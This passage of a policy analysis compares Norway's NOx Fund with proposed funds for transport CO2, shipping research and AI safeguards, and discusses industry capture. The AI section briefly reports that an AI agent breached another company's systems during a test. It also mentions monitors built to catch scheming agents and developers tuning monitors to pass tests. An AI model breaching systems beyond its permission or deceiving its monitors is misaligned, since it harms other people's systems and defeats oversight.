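In October 2012, two commissioners announced that the EU would start by monitoring ships' CO2 emissions. The EU eventually chose emissions trading, which has applied to shipping since 2024.

### A Norwegian CO2 fund for commercial transport

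Norway already charged a CO2 duty on diesel, so a CO2 fund had a tax to build on. In the 2010s the employers' organisation NHO, one of the founders of the NOx Fund, proposed a similar fund for commercial transport. According to *A CO2-fund for the transport industry*, firms that committed to greener fleets would pay a lower duty per litre of fuel than other firms. Each year at the time, Norway's 70,000 lorries emitted about 2.5 million tonnes of CO2 and incurred more than NOK 1.2 billion in CO2 duty, or about NOK 480 per tonne.

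NHO commissioned THEMA Consulting Group's *Teknologiutvikling og incentiver for klimavennlig næringstransport* (2018), a study of the technology. It describes a full exemption from the CO2 tax in return for a collective commitment to cut emissions, under an agreement with the environment ministry. *A CO2 fund for the transport industry*, by the Institute of Transport Economics (TØI), suggests setting the fund's income as a percentage of the existing duty. The fund would pay towards the extra cost of cleaner vehicles and part of the cost of filling stations.

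Heavy transport had no good equivalent of SCR. TØI found that supporting biodiesel vehicles would be most cost-effective but warned that sustainable fuel might be scarce. THEMA Consulting Group thought batteries would suit vans, city buses and short, fixed routes, but that other options would probably be better for heavy long-distance transport until 2030. Hydrogen vehicles were still at the demonstration stage. Norway wanted half of all new lorries to be zero-emission by 2030, which the consultants considered an especially demanding target.

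By a rough calculation, a CO2 fund could have supported few zero-emission lorries in its early years. Suppose it charged half the CO2 duty and collected NOK 600 million a year. If a zero-emission lorry cost NOK 1.5 million more than a diesel one and the fund paid 80% of the difference, it could have supported 500 lorries a year, or 0.7% of the fleet. The average lorry emitted about 36 tonnes of CO2 a year, so the grant would have come to about NOK 3,400 per tonne over ten years, seven times the duty. The NOx Fund's grants from 2018 to 2024 cost only slightly more than the NOx tax on the same basis. The NOK 1.5 million difference is an assumption, and it would have fallen as manufacturers built more electric lorries.

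The lack of affordable technology also made it hard to set a collective target. According to a headline in *CO2-fond*, a collection of Teknisk Ukeblad's articles on the subject, a fund could cut heavy transport's emissions by 20–40%. But the study for NHO did not recommend how large the cuts should be, although the state and the business organisations were already discussing terms.

The fund had some support in Stortinget, the Norwegian parliament. In the 2016–17 session, a Centre Party committee member argued that general increases in fuel duty would hardly affect emissions and that NHO's fund could be an alternative. MTLogistikk's *CO2-fond*, a similar collection from a transport magazine, includes a report that a budget deal had secured the fund. In a later article, NHO's head threatened to break off contact with the government unless it helped set up the fund.

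Parliament then voted against it, probably on 31 January 2019. That day's agenda includes a set of climate proposals, one of which asked the government to negotiate a binding agreement and a CO2 fund modelled on the NOx Fund (Stortinget, 2019).

The government preferred its existing support schemes, such as those run by Enova. It also had more revenue to lose than in 2008, because the CO2 duty was an established source of income, unlike the NOx tax, which was new at the time. Cheaper diesel would have given firms less reason to load lorries better or drive less.

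Enova opened a fund for zero-emission commercial vehicles in 2019. Unlike the NOx Fund, it pays grants with state money, and firms still owe the full CO2 duty. For the same grant, a haulage company therefore has a stronger reason to replace a diesel lorry than it would have had under NHO's plan. But the company pays more in total, and the industry has not promised the state a specific cut in emissions.

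Calls for a CO2 fund continued after the vote. NHO (2020) again asked for one in its response to a national climate study. The environmental group ZERO's first choice for using CO2 tax revenue in the 2023 budget was a fund like the NOx Fund, with Enova as the alternative.

Two members of parliament also wanted to use the model in the oil industry. Their proposal, set out in Stortinget's *Innst. 106 S (2018–2019)*, would have raised the offshore CO2 tax and put the extra money into a fund for emission-free production. Oil companies had much less reason to support this than to support the NOx Fund, because it would have increased their tax instead of replacing it.

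### An international fund for shipping research

In December 2019, eight shipping organisations asked the International Maritime Organization (IMO) to create a fund for research into ships with low or zero carbon emissions. *The Path to a Carbon-Free Maritime Industry* (Butler, 2020), testimony to a committee of the US House of Representatives, reprints the proposal. Butler headed the World Shipping Council, one of the eight organisations.

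Shipping companies would pay $2 for each tonne of fuel they bought for their ships. International shipping used at least 250 million tonnes a year, so this would raise about $500 million a year, or $5 billion over ten years. The companies would pay the fund directly, and it would compare the payments with fuel data the IMO already collected. Each ship would need a certificate of payment, which inspectors could check in port.

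Burning a tonne of fuel oil produces about 3.1 tonnes of CO2, so the charge came to about $0.65 per tonne of CO2. Air Freight News reported that the charge was less than 0.5% of the price of a common ship fuel, and that the shipping company Maersk and the commodity trader Trafigura had proposed charges hundreds of times higher. The National's *Shipping industry fails to back world first CO2 charge* (2021) explains that the fund's supporters didn't intend the charge to change how shipping companies behaved.

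The fund would pay for applied research and prototypes, and its draft rules discouraged direct grants to shipowners, shipyards and energy producers. The rules also suggested that anyone should be able to license the resulting patents on fair terms. This makes sense for research, but it means that shipowners who didn't contribute could get the same benefits as those who did.

The organisations therefore wanted the payments to be mandatory. But unlike in Norway, there was no tax that companies could avoid by paying into the fund. Governments would have had to agree to a new charge first, probably by amending MARPOL, the international treaty on pollution from ships.

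The fund also would have had no cheap technology to pay for, which is why the industry proposed research. According to the proposal, large ships crossing oceans had no commercially viable alternative to fossil fuels. The fund would not have had a collective emission target either. The IMO wanted to cut shipping's emissions by at least half between 2008 and 2050, but companies would have owed nothing extra if they missed that goal. The fund's work would have been complete once the IMO agreed that suitable fuels and engines could be made available across the industry.

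An 11-member board of experts from outside government would have chosen the projects. A 13-member nominating committee would have drawn up lists of candidates for the board. Seven of the committee's members would have come from the shipping industry, three from governments, and three from universities and environmental groups. The IMO's secretary-general would have picked the first chair from the committee's list, and the chair would then have picked the other ten board members. Board members could not have voted on projects in which they had a conflict of interest.

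A group of IMO member states would have approved the research fund's annual budget but could not have approved or rejected individual projects. This would have given governments more direct control than Norway has over the NOx Fund. But Norway can judge its fund by members' emissions, whereas the IMO would have had to rely mainly on the research fund's progress reports and accounts. Research can also fail even when it is managed well.

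Governments declined to approve the fund in November 2021. In March 2022 its supporters offered 10% of the money to projects in developing economies, including small island states, according to Daily Cargo News. The IMO's environment committee rejected the plan that June. ENGINE's *IMO votes against shipping decarbonisation fund* (2022) names Greece, Denmark, Japan and Singapore among the supporters, but doesn't name any state that objected.

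BNN Bloomberg (2021) reported one of the main objections, that a global organisation rather than a sovereign state would in effect be taxing shipping. The International Chamber of Shipping, which represents more than 80% of the world's merchant fleet, replied that governments and taxpayers would not have to pay anything. That did not address some governments' worries about the precedent, and the proposal itself said that the fund's payment system could later provide part of the structure for a carbon levy. Supporters still insisted that the fund was not a market-based measure, the IMO's term for policies such as carbon pricing, but Lloyd's List's *Shipping's R&D fund proposal given a third shot at survival* noted that the distinction might become less clear once governments discussed the two together.

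The chamber blamed the rejection on short-sighted political manoeuvring, according to Port News. But a $2 charge was also unlikely to satisfy governments that wanted a price high enough to cut emissions.

The same disagreement has held up a much larger plan, the IMO's proposed Net-Zero Framework, which would combine a global fuel standard with a price on greenhouse gas emissions. According to BIMCO (2025), a shipowners' association that also backed the research fund, the United States and other states strongly rejected any UN scheme to collect money. S&P Global's *IMO member states delay green bunker talks by a year* (2025) reports that 57 countries voted in October 2025 to postpone the decision for a year. According to Argus Media's *IMO net-zero framework consensus remains elusive* (2026), member states still disagreed in May 2026 and planned further talks before November. If they adopt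 the framework, shipping companies will for the first time face a global charge that an industry fund could offer to reduce.

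## 2023–2026: What a pooled safeguard fund for AI developers would need

AI developers face no charge that an industry fund could offer to reduce, but several already pool money for safety. That money goes to outside researchers, whereas the NOx Fund pays members to install equipment in their own ships and plants. An equivalent fund for AI would pay developers for safeguards that lower the risk of harm from their own systems, such as protection against model theft, testing before release and monitoring of models in use.

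### The money developers already give

The AI Safety Fund is the nearest thing to an industry fund. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, the founders of an association called the Frontier Model Forum, started it in October 2023 with several philanthropic donors. Its total budget is just over $10 million, according to the Forum's *AI Safety Fund*. The NOx Fund collects about ten times that much each year, roughly NOK 1 billion ($100 million).

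In December 2025 the AI Safety Fund announced more than $5 million in grants to 11 recipients, chosen from over 100 proposals (Frontier Model Forum, *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*). Apollo Research is building monitors to detect scheming by AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. SecureBio is testing whether agents could do things that enable large-scale harm. The Meridian Institute, an independent administrator, ran the fund until 2025, when the institute decided to close. The forum has managed the money since then, so the companies' own association now oversees the choice of recipients.

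Developers also contribute to the Alignment Project, a programme run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. It funds alignment research, which looks for ways to make AI systems do what people intend. OpenAI gave £5.6 million of the programme's £27 million, according to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business are among the other backers. The first 60 grants went to applicants such as LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and a group of economists from Yale and MIT. The institute shortlisted 101 of more than 800 applications, and expert reviewers and a moderation board then assessed the full proposals. According to OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, the company's money doesn't influence the selection.

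Company foundations have far more to spend, though only some of it is for AI safety. Zaremba reports in *Resilience in the age of AI* that in 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, the company's nonprofit, was finalising more than $130 million in grants for what it calls AI resilience. The programme covers biological threats, cybersecurity, the effects of AI on young people and the safety of AI models. The foundation chooses the recipients itself. It has also promised $25 billion over the coming years, but that sum covers medical research as well.

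Some developers give help in other forms. The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI committed $1 billion, including AI tools, training and technical aid, to the cybersecurity of essential American services. Thinking Machines Lab offers outside researchers up to $50,000 each in credits for its model-training service, according to its *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026).

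It is easier to argue that these grants pay for something new than that grants to developers would. A university group usually can't do the research without funding, while a large AI company can buy its own monitoring software. But a grant to a university doesn't make any company install what the researchers invent.

### Proposals to tax AI

*Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) surveys proposals to make AI companies pay for the harm they cause or share their gains. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a one-time tax on large AI companies, based on their stock, to start a public wealth fund. Senator Mark Kelly wants technology firms to contribute to a fund for workers, infrastructure and environmental measures. As Faivre and Cen describe them, neither plan would refund what a company spends on safeguards.

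One option in their survey comes closer to a refund. A government could lower the tax for firms whose systems do well on agreed tests of safety, fairness or privacy. This would reward results, regardless of how much the firm had spent. Faivre and Cen warn that firms might learn to pass the tests while doing little to reduce the underlying risk.

Other proposals would fix the share of resources that goes to safety, and Gan (2026) mentions several in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*. Bengio and colleagues called in 2024 for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wants developers to devote a minimum share of their computing power to safety research that outsiders can see. The economist Charles Jones has asked whether a tax on AI chips should pay for such research.

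*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) uses an economic model to compare audits, fines and subsidies. In the model, all three increase developers' investment in safety. Audits and fines cost the regulator nothing extra, but they reduce profits and might slow the adoption of AI. Subsidies, by contrast, raise profits, but somebody has to pay for them. A Norwegian-style fund would collect that money from the industry.

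### A tax for those who stay out

AI developers face no equivalent of Norway's NOx tax if they stay out of a fund. Virginia has approved what Faivre and Cen think is the first American tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use, but the amount a developer owes would not depend on its safeguards. Without a tax that does, a company trying to save money would join a fund only if it expected to get back at least what it paid in. A fund can't offer that to everyone, because it can't pay out more than it collects.

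A legislature could create a backstop fairly quickly. Norway began charging its NOx tax less than a year after announcing it. Faivre and Cen point out that in the United States, Congress can pass major tax measures by a simple majority, while many other laws need a larger majority to overcome a filibuster.

A tax might also drive developers abroad, since it is easier to train a model in another country than to move an oil platform. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) propose in *Position* to tax tokens, the small units of text that AI models process, at the point of sale. The tax would apply where customers use a model, wherever the developer runs it. A foreign company would owe tax on its local sales, much as a foreign ship owes NOx tax for sailing between Norwegian ports.

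### Something to charge for

A ship's fuel use gives a fair estimate of its NOx emissions, but nobody has a similar way to estimate the risk from an AI system. Faivre and Cen call the probability and the expected harm of an AI catastrophe inherently speculative. Gan tries two starting probabilities in a model, and the same rule for funding safety research lowers one from 75% to 51% and the other from 25% to 14%. A fund that paid for each percentage point of reduction would therefore pay more than twice as much for the same rule if it used the higher starting probability. In practice, the fund would have to charge for something it can count, even if that only roughly matches the risk.

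The fund could base its charges on developers' revenue, computing power or reported incidents. Suppose two developers have to raise $500 million between them. Developer A earns $40 billion a year, spends $30 billion on computing power and reports 30 incidents in which its systems did something harmful or unauthorised. Developer B, which is newer, earns $10 billion, spends $20 billion on computing power and reports 10 incidents.

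| Basis of the charge | A pays, $ million | B pays, $ million | How a firm could pay less without being safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of revenue | 400 | 100 | Book sales in another country |
| 1% of spending on computing power | 300 | 200 | Train models in another country, or more efficiently |
| $12.5 million per reported incident | 375 | 125 | Report fewer incidents |

Revenue is the easiest measure to check, because companies already report it and tax authorities already audit it. But B would pay only a quarter as much as A even if it were training an equally dangerous model, and a company that had not yet sold anything would pay nothing.

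Computing power follows the scale of development more closely. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) mentions a tax on the number of calculations each company uses. Gan cites research showing that outsiders can detect and count computing power, and that cloud companies can see whether a customer is training a model or running a finished one. But safety research uses computing power too. If the fund exempted safety research, developers would have a reason to label other research as safety work, and Gan notes that the two are hard to tell apart. Exempting smaller models would create another loophole. Faivre and Cen expect firms to restructure their work to stay just below any size threshold.

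Incidents are closest to actual harm, but a charge on reported incidents gives companies a financial reason not to report them. In the example, A would save $187.5 million by leaving out half of its reports. A Norwegian shipowner may also be tempted to underreport, but an inspector can measure the ship's exhaust. An incident inside an AI company may leave outsiders nothing to inspect. A fine for hiding incidents would make better use of incident information than a charge on reported ones.

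Revenue is probably the best basis for a first fund's levy, simply because it would work. But it has a serious weakness compared with a NOx fee. A shipowner who cuts NOx emissions pays a lower fee from then on, while a developer that installs a safeguard would owe the same levy as before, so the grant would have to provide the whole incentive to install it.

### A shared limit with a penalty

The AI Futures Project has proposed a monthly ceiling on risk, like the emission ceilings in the NOx Agreement, but enforcing it would require a way to measure that risk, which nobody has. Developers could more easily promise to spend a certain amount on safety, much as the first two NOx Agreements set targets for completed measures.

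One weakness of a spending target is that developers could meet it on paper by relabelling existing research. In Gan's main scenario, a developer uses 50% of its computing power for research that makes models more capable, 5% for safety research and 45% for customers. If the members of a fund promised to double the safety share to 10%, a developer could comply by relabelling a tenth of its capability research as safety research. Some of this relabelling might even be honest, because safety research can also make models more capable.

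Free riding would probably be less of a problem than in Norway. If four equally large developers shared a penalty, each would pay a quarter of it, and each would have the means to watch the other three.

The bigger difficulty is that the penalty comes after the harm. In Norway, members can make up for a bad year with a good one, but a later payment can't recover a stolen AI model, and a sufficiently bad accident might leave nobody to collect the penalty.

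### Many firms with different costs

A tonne of NOx removed from a ferry counts as much toward Norway's treaty limit as a tonne removed from a factory, so the NOx Fund can shift work to the firms with the lowest costs. Safeguards aren't interchangeable in this way. If thieves steal one company's model, good security at another company doesn't make up for it. There are also few leading AI developers. Four companies founded the Frontier Model Forum, while 840 firms belonged to the NOx Agreement in 2019. With so few members, a fund would also raise harder questions about board control and competition law.

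Pooling can still save money when members buy something they can all use. Suppose it costs $20 million to develop a good test for whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon. Four developers that each built their own test would spend $80 million in total, while a fund would spend $20 million. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF*, the AI Safety Fund has already supported work of this kind by helping to fund the development of SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test.

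*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) gives a related reason why developers probably do too little exploratory safety research. Such research has large upfront costs, and many of its benefits go to other companies. This is a good reason to pool money, but for shared research rather than grants for members' own equipment. The AI Safety Fund, though small, may already have the better design in this respect.

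A fund could find more members among the thousands of companies that adapt or resell other companies' models. These companies vary more in size and costs than the leading developers do. But Faivre and Cen warn that a charge on every kind of training could discourage them from making useful adjustments to the models they buy.

### Safeguards that a fund could pay for

Grants suit things that a developer can buy, install and show to an inspector. The fund could pay for security measures, such as better access controls or isolated computers for testing risky models. Developers need such measures. The Straits Times reports that during a test in July 2026, an OpenAI agent breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for open-source AI. The fund could also pay for monitoring software and testing tools, which several recipients of the AI Safety Fund are already building. Faculty AI, for example,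 is automating the search for biosecurity risks in models.

It is much harder to know how well such safeguards work. The NOx Fund could pay for SCR because engineers knew roughly how much NOx it removed. Safeguards may also become outdated quickly. The UK AI Security Institute warns that methods that work for today's models may not keep working as systems become more capable. A monitor designed for one generation of models might need replacing after a year or two, while a gas-fuelled ship can run for thirty years.

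A fund could still give grants, but a single payment on installation would be a poor choice. Monitoring needs staff and computing power every day, just as an SCR system needs urea, so a developer can save money by switching it off. The fund could instead pay for each year in which an inspector finds the safeguard in use and up to date.

The fund would do little to reward a developer for delaying or limiting a model. Suppose a developer could postpone a release by a month to finish its tests, losing $500 million in sales. A 1% levy on sales would fall by $5 million, and the developer would get no grant. If it released the model on time and bought a $100 million monitoring system, the fund could pay $80 million. The fund would therefore favour the purchase even if the delay were much safer. Hagem and colleagues found the same bias towards equipment in grants for cutting NOx.

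Paying for the delay would be worse. A developer could announce an early release date it never expected to meet and then collect a grant for missing it. Paying a company to withhold a product might also break competition law.

The bias could matter a great deal. In Gan's model, extra computing power for safety can come from customers or from capability research. Taking it from capability research delays new models, which gives safety researchers more time to prepare for them. This becomes the cheaper option once capability research takes up more than about 64% of the total. Gan reports that, according to one leading developer's accounts for 2026, at least 73% of its spending on computing power was for uses other than serving paying customers. On those figures, slowing down would be a cheap way to improve safety, but a fund for equipment would never pay for it.

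Gan's model includes only one developer and represents its rivals as a fixed deadline, so it can't show whether a company would risk slowing down on its own. A state that wanted slower or more limited releases would need to require them by law, with or without a fund.

### Someone to check the work

The NOx Fund relies on DNV, which already had experience inspecting ships. AI has no equally established inspector. Faivre and Cen describe the tools for auditing and evaluating AI as still in their infancy, and public bodies have little money to develop them. For the 2026 budget year, Congress provided up to $10 million for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal office that works on testing AI. That is 2% of a $500 million levy.

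Outsiders sometimes get to examine a developer's systems. The nonprofit Redwood Research, for example, investigated the Hugging Face breach. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Redwood runs on a $36 million grant and that the next wave of such funding depends on AI companies going public. Investigators may therefore have the least to spend when the companies they watch are doing badly. A levy could give them a steadier income, but the money would still come from those companies, a conflict of interest similar to DNV's in Norway.

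The fund would need to check both what members owe and whether their safeguards work. For a levy on tokens, Irwin and colleagues suggest audits in stages. Auditors would first verify token counts from outside the company, the authorities could set tax rates from industry norms, and full inspections inside the company would come last. Auditors of a revenue levy could rely largely on ordinary accounts.

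Checking a safeguard would take more work. Suppose outside testers stage 100 harmful actions by an AI agent, and a company's monitor catches 60 before an upgrade and 90 afterwards. The fund could tie its grant to that improvement, as the NOx Fund ties its grants to kilograms of NOx cut, and pay less if the monitor caught only 75. The company would have a strong incentive to tune its monitor to the test, so the testers would have to keep their methods secret and change them often. Even then, the result would only show how well the monitor catches staged actions, which may differ from real ones.

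### What a 1% levy would buy

If members' combined revenue were $50 billion a year, a fund that charged them 1% of it would raise $500 million a year. If the fund paid 80% of the cost of each safeguard, that would support safeguards costing $625 million in total, with members paying the other $125 million themselves.

Members would have bought some of these safeguards anyway. Zaremba writes that AI companies already invest substantial resources in model safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* models a developer that gains from safety even without grants, because business customers will pay more for access to a safer model. If members would have bought 70% of the safeguards without the fund, only $187.5 million of the spending is new, and the fund has paid $2.67 in grants for each new dollar.

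The 70% is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it. If members would have bought a share *a* of the safeguards anyway, each additional dollar of safeguards takes 0.8 / (1 − *a*) dollars of grants.

| Share that members would have bought anyway | New safeguards, $ million | Grants per new dollar, $ |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 625 | 0.80 |
| 20% | 500 | 1.00 |
| 50% | 312.5 | 1.60 |
| 70% | 187.5 | 2.67 |
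| 90% | 62.5 | 8.00 |

Nobody has managed to measure this share for Norway's fund, even though engines are much easier to study than what happens inside an AI company.

The industry as a whole pays less than $2.67 for each additional dollar of safeguards. Of the $500 million in grants, $350 million pays for safeguards that members would have bought anyway. That money moves between members, from companies that spend less on safety to those that already spend a lot, which some people might think is a good result. Together, the members spend $187.5 million more than they would have without the fund, and they get $187.5 million worth of additional safeguards.

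The calculation looks worse for the state. If it taxed developers outside the fund at 3% of revenue to make them join, a developer with $10 billion in revenue would save $200 million a year by paying the fund's 1% levy instead. If every developer joined, the state would give up $1.5 billion a year in tax, or $8 for each additional dollar spent on safeguards. It could instead collect the tax and spend the money on inspectors and research.

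The fund could also give the whole $500 million to outside researchers, as the AI Safety Fund does. If none of their work would have happened otherwise, each dollar of grants buys a dollar of new research. A dollar of grants to members buys more than a dollar of new safeguards only if members would have bought less than 20% of those safeguards anyway. A dollar of research and a dollar of installed security aren't equally useful, and outsiders can't install anything in a developer's systems. Still, the comparison suggests that the fund should pay members only for safeguards they would be unlikely to buy on their own.

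One way to do this is to pay only for spending above what each member spent the year before. In the example, the fund would then ignore the first $437.5 million and could support up to $625 million of additional safeguards, if members had that much worth buying. But companies that had always taken safety seriously would get less than those that had neglected it. A company could also put off a purchase for a year to lower its baseline.

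The levy could start above 1% and fall later. Gan finds that safety research should be largest at the beginning, relative to what customers receive, because early knowledge lowers the risk in every later month. If members' revenue doubled from $50 billion in the first year to $100 billion in the second, a constant 1% levy would raise $500 million and then $1 billion. A levy of 2% in the first year and 0.5% in the second would raise the same $1.5 billion in total, but two-thirds of it would arrive in the first year. The NOx Fund, by contrast, raised its fees only after ten years.

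## Who would control the money: the risk of capture

If AI developers ran a safeguard fund, they would decide how much they paid in, which safeguards qualified and who received grants. This creates a risk of capture, in which the firms that a public-interest scheme should discipline steer it towards their own interests. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation and shape it for their own benefit.

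Members of an industry-run fund can capture it by setting low fees, giving grants to projects they wanted anyway, commissioning the studies the government relies on when deciding whether to renew the scheme, or using the fund as an argument against stricter rules. Norway's NOx Fund gives its members all four opportunities. There is much less evidence of actual capture, meaning decisions that favoured members and that an outsider with the same information probably wouldn't have made.

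### Low fees

The business organisations own the NOx Fund, and its board sets the fees. Under the fund's contract with its members, the board can charge one industry a higher rate than the others only if that industry's organisation agrees. The oil and gas association could therefore have blocked a higher rate for its members than for shipowners.

The fees stayed the same from 2008 to 2017 while the tax rose, but this is weak evidence of capture. The grants made up for the low fees, the organisations met their targets, and the board raised the fees once the state's demands became stricter in 2018. The EFTA Surveillance Authority notes that the total firms pay depends on what they must do to stay below the ceiling. Members who wanted to pay less therefore had more to gain from a looser ceiling than from a board that kept fees low.

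The state negotiates the ceilings and has twice eased the terms, lowering the first agreement's target and raising the third's ceilings. Both changes followed new emission data, so they don't show that the state gave in to pressure. But both helped the firms, whose own reports supply much of the data.

The clearest case of influence came before the fund existed, when business organisations pressed parliament for the tax exemption. This was ordinary lobbying, but the exemption was worth far more to firms than any later decision on fees.

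### Grants for projects that members wanted anyway

Nobody knows how many of the fund's projects would have gone ahead without its grants. Even a high number wouldn't prove capture, because an honest board can also misjudge which projects need a grant.

Favouritism would be stronger evidence of capture. The next table compares the board's membership in 2019 with the Norwegian finance ministry's figures for the grants the fund paid from 2018 to 2024. The table leaves out NHO, the employers' organisation that provided the chair, because it represents several industries.

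| Sector | Board seats | Share of the sectors' NOx emissions, 2024 | Share of grants | Grant per kg of yearly cut, NOK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shipping | 2 | 27% | 54% | 323 |
| Oil and gas | 1 | 42% | 21% | 265 |
| Fishing | 1 | 7% | 13% | 243 |
| Industry and mining | None, but one deputy | 17% | 12% | 234 |
| Aviation | None | 7% | 0% | – |

Shipping had the most seats, the largest share of the money and the highest grant per kilogram. If the fund had paid shipowners the same amount per kilogram as factories, it would have spent about NOK 750 million less on ships. But the fund pays more for gas and battery propulsion, which it expects to last longer, and these are mostly used on ships. Oil and gas also had a seat, yet its share of the money was half its share of emissions. The pattern is consistent with favouritism but is weak evidence of it.

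A better test would be to see how often the board overruled the recommendations of DNV, the company that checks applications, and which industries benefited. The main public evaluation, by Grieg and colleagues, didn't do this. It assessed the effects of the policy, not the fund's own practices.

### Studies for the fund's own negotiations

The fund has repeatedly commissioned evidence about its own future, including Vista Analyse's reports on the cost of the full tax and DNV's 2026 analysis of early repeal. This is the best-documented conflict of interest in the scheme. It doesn't mean the consultants changed their results. Vista Analyse's 2024 study did not help the fund's case, since it found that most types of vessel could afford the tax at its current rate.

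The choice of question matters more. Vista Analyse describes its task as assessing how a higher NOx tax would affect business. Even an honest answer would not cover what the state could do with the revenue or whether a smaller exemption would be enough. If the fund pays for most of the studies, officials will know much more about the costs of ending the scheme than about the benefits.

DNV also has a conflict of interest, because the fund pays it and would probably need it less if the tax ended. DNV calls its work for the fund "independent quality assurance", but it is independent of the firms that apply for grants, not of the fund.

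The state also had the evaluation by Grieg and colleagues, which the fund didn't pay for. But it came almost two years after the environment ministry had signed the extension to 2027, too late to have much influence on that decision.

### Holding off stricter rules

The fund doesn't pay for emission cuts that the law already requires, which gives members a reason to oppose new requirements. Suppose a shipowner plans to install an SCR system costing NOK 8 million. With an 80% grant, the owner would pay NOK 1.6 million. If the state made the system compulsory before the owner applied, the owner would pay the full NOK 8 million.

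It's hard to blame the fund for Norway's decision not to set stricter standards for ships, because the trade ministry had opposed special Norwegian rules before the fund existed. International limits on new ship engines also became stricter while the fund was operating.

In 2026 Offshore Norge and Norsk Industri asked the state to keep the tax until 2030, which firms trying to escape regulation would be unlikely to do. The request instead suggests a risk that those who receive grants from a fund or work for it will defend it after it is no longer needed.

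### What limited the members' influence

The emission ceiling was probably the most important protection. A self-interested board could give too much money to one industry, but all members would still owe a penalty if total emissions exceeded the ceiling. The Norwegian Environment Agency, not the fund, decides whether members have met it. If the agreement ends without a replacement, firms owe the full tax, so the organisations can't keep the exemption by refusing to negotiate.

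The agreements also expire, and each extension needs approval from the EFTA Surveillance Authority. In 2024 Norway confirmed that it would publish every aid award above €100,000. At about NOK 11.50 to the euro, that covers any firm whose exempt emissions exceed roughly 45 tonnes a year.

But the authority relies mainly on what Norway tells it, and it doesn't review the fund's individual grants. Nobody on the fund's board represents the state, environmental groups or people harmed by pollution. Members must also promise loyalty to the fund and to any of its decisions that affect them, which may discourage some from criticising it in public.

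### Britain's gambling charity

Gambling companies in Britain used to pay voluntarily for research, prevention and treatment related to gambling harm. Most of the money went through GambleAware, a charity that chose the recipients. Companies had to contribute something to keep their licences, but they could choose the amount, according to the Gambling Commission, the regulator. When the government announced a compulsory levy in November 2024, it said that some companies had paid as little as £1 a year.

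According to Vixio's *UK Gambling Act Review*, the industry gave 0.1% of its profits through the charity. The figure is probably 0.1% of gross gambling yield, the money companies keep after paying out winnings. Under a separate arrangement, the largest operators also gave 1% of their yield to prevent harm.

The levy began on 6 April 2025, with rates from 0.1% to 1.1% of yield and online companies paying the most. An online company with a yield of £100 million now owes £1.1 million. Previously, it would have paid £100,000 if it gave 0.1%, or about £1 million if it was one of the large operators giving 1%. For those large operators, the main change is that they no longer have any say over how much they pay or where the money goes.

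GambleAware's critics thought it was too close to its donors, and Vixio's *GambleAware’s Demise Stokes Fears Over Future Of UK Research, Treatment* reports their charge that a wish not to upset the companies had compromised the charity's research. Proving this would require showing that the charity had dropped or softened particular studies. But the suspicion alone did damage. In 2022 England's National Health Service stopped taking GambleAware's money for its gambling clinics, partly because patients were uncomfortable with treatment that the industry had paid for.

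The charity rejected the criticism, and its chief executive, Zoë Osmond, defended its independence in a letter to a parliamentary committee in April 2025. GambleAware had also long called for a compulsory levy, which would be odd for an organisation under the industry's control. In its response to the government's consultation, it said it hoped the levy would end the "unhelpful distraction" of debates about its independence. But SBC News (2026) reports that GambleAware wanted to keep distributing the money, so it had an interest of its own.

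The UK government gave that job to public bodies instead. It aims to raise £100 million a year, with half of the money going to treatment, 30% to prevention and 20% to research. It says that decisions on prevention in England will be fully independent of the industry. GambleAware (2025) announced that its work would pass to the new bodies by April 2026, and the charity closed in March 2026.

The change didn't end the argument. Focus Gaming News' *UK gambling minister says levy board will prevent conflicts of interest* reports that the national research funder invited industry representatives to take part in a new research centre. A group of experts objected that this threatened the chance of a fresh start. The minister said that a board overseeing the levy would prevent conflicts of interest. The industry, meanwhile, fears that the new bodies will shut it out and fund hostile or less effective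 projects.

Public control has also had drawbacks. Gamban, which makes software that blocks gambling websites, lost its public funding in England because it is a limited company, according to SBC News. It now charges users in England and Scotland a subscription. Barring companies from public funding may protect against capture, but in this case it also made a useful safeguard more expensive for users.

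GambleAware was easier to attack than the NOx Fund partly because it had no equivalent of an emission ceiling. The NOx Fund can answer its critics by pointing to its members' measured emissions. A charity that pays for research and advice can't easily prove it has reduced harm, so people judge it by who pays for it. An AI fund would have the same problem because there is no reliable measure of AI risk.

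### Why AI developers could capture a fund more easily

The leading AI developers are few and large, so each has much more to gain from a favourable decision than a typical member of the NOx Fund. Suppose one member of an AI fund has revenue of $20 billion a year. If the board lowered the levy from 1% of revenue to 0.75%, that company would save $50 million a year, enough to pay for a lot of lobbying. A Norwegian company with one ship emitting 80 tonnes of NOx a year would save only NOK 80,000 a year if the fee fell by NOK 1 per kilogram.

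The developers are also direct rivals, so each has good reason to object if the fund pays too much for a competitor's security. But all of them gain from a low levy and weak rules, so rivalry should do more to keep the money fairly divided than to keep the total high enough. Rivals might also block a good project because it would help a competitor, or define an approved safeguard so that only their own product qualifies.

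The state knows much less about AI systems than the developers do, and the developers usually hold the records needed to judge a safeguard. Outside researchers often need the companies' permission to study the systems, and some also depend on the companies' grants. The fund's members could therefore control both the budget for studies and the data when a legislature was deciding whether to renew the fund.

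AI companies already lobby heavily. In 2024 OpenAI opposed a California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to adopt safety plans, and the governor vetoed it. Anthropic, by contrast, told the governor that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. In 2025 investors and technology executives, including OpenAI's president, launched a political group called Leading the Future with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation of AI. If the industry had a safety fund, it could also argue against such bills by saying that it was already paying for safety work.

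A scheme copied from Norway would give AI developers stronger incentives to misuse the fund and make misuse harder for outsiders to notice, though none of this shows that developers would misuse it.

### Competition law

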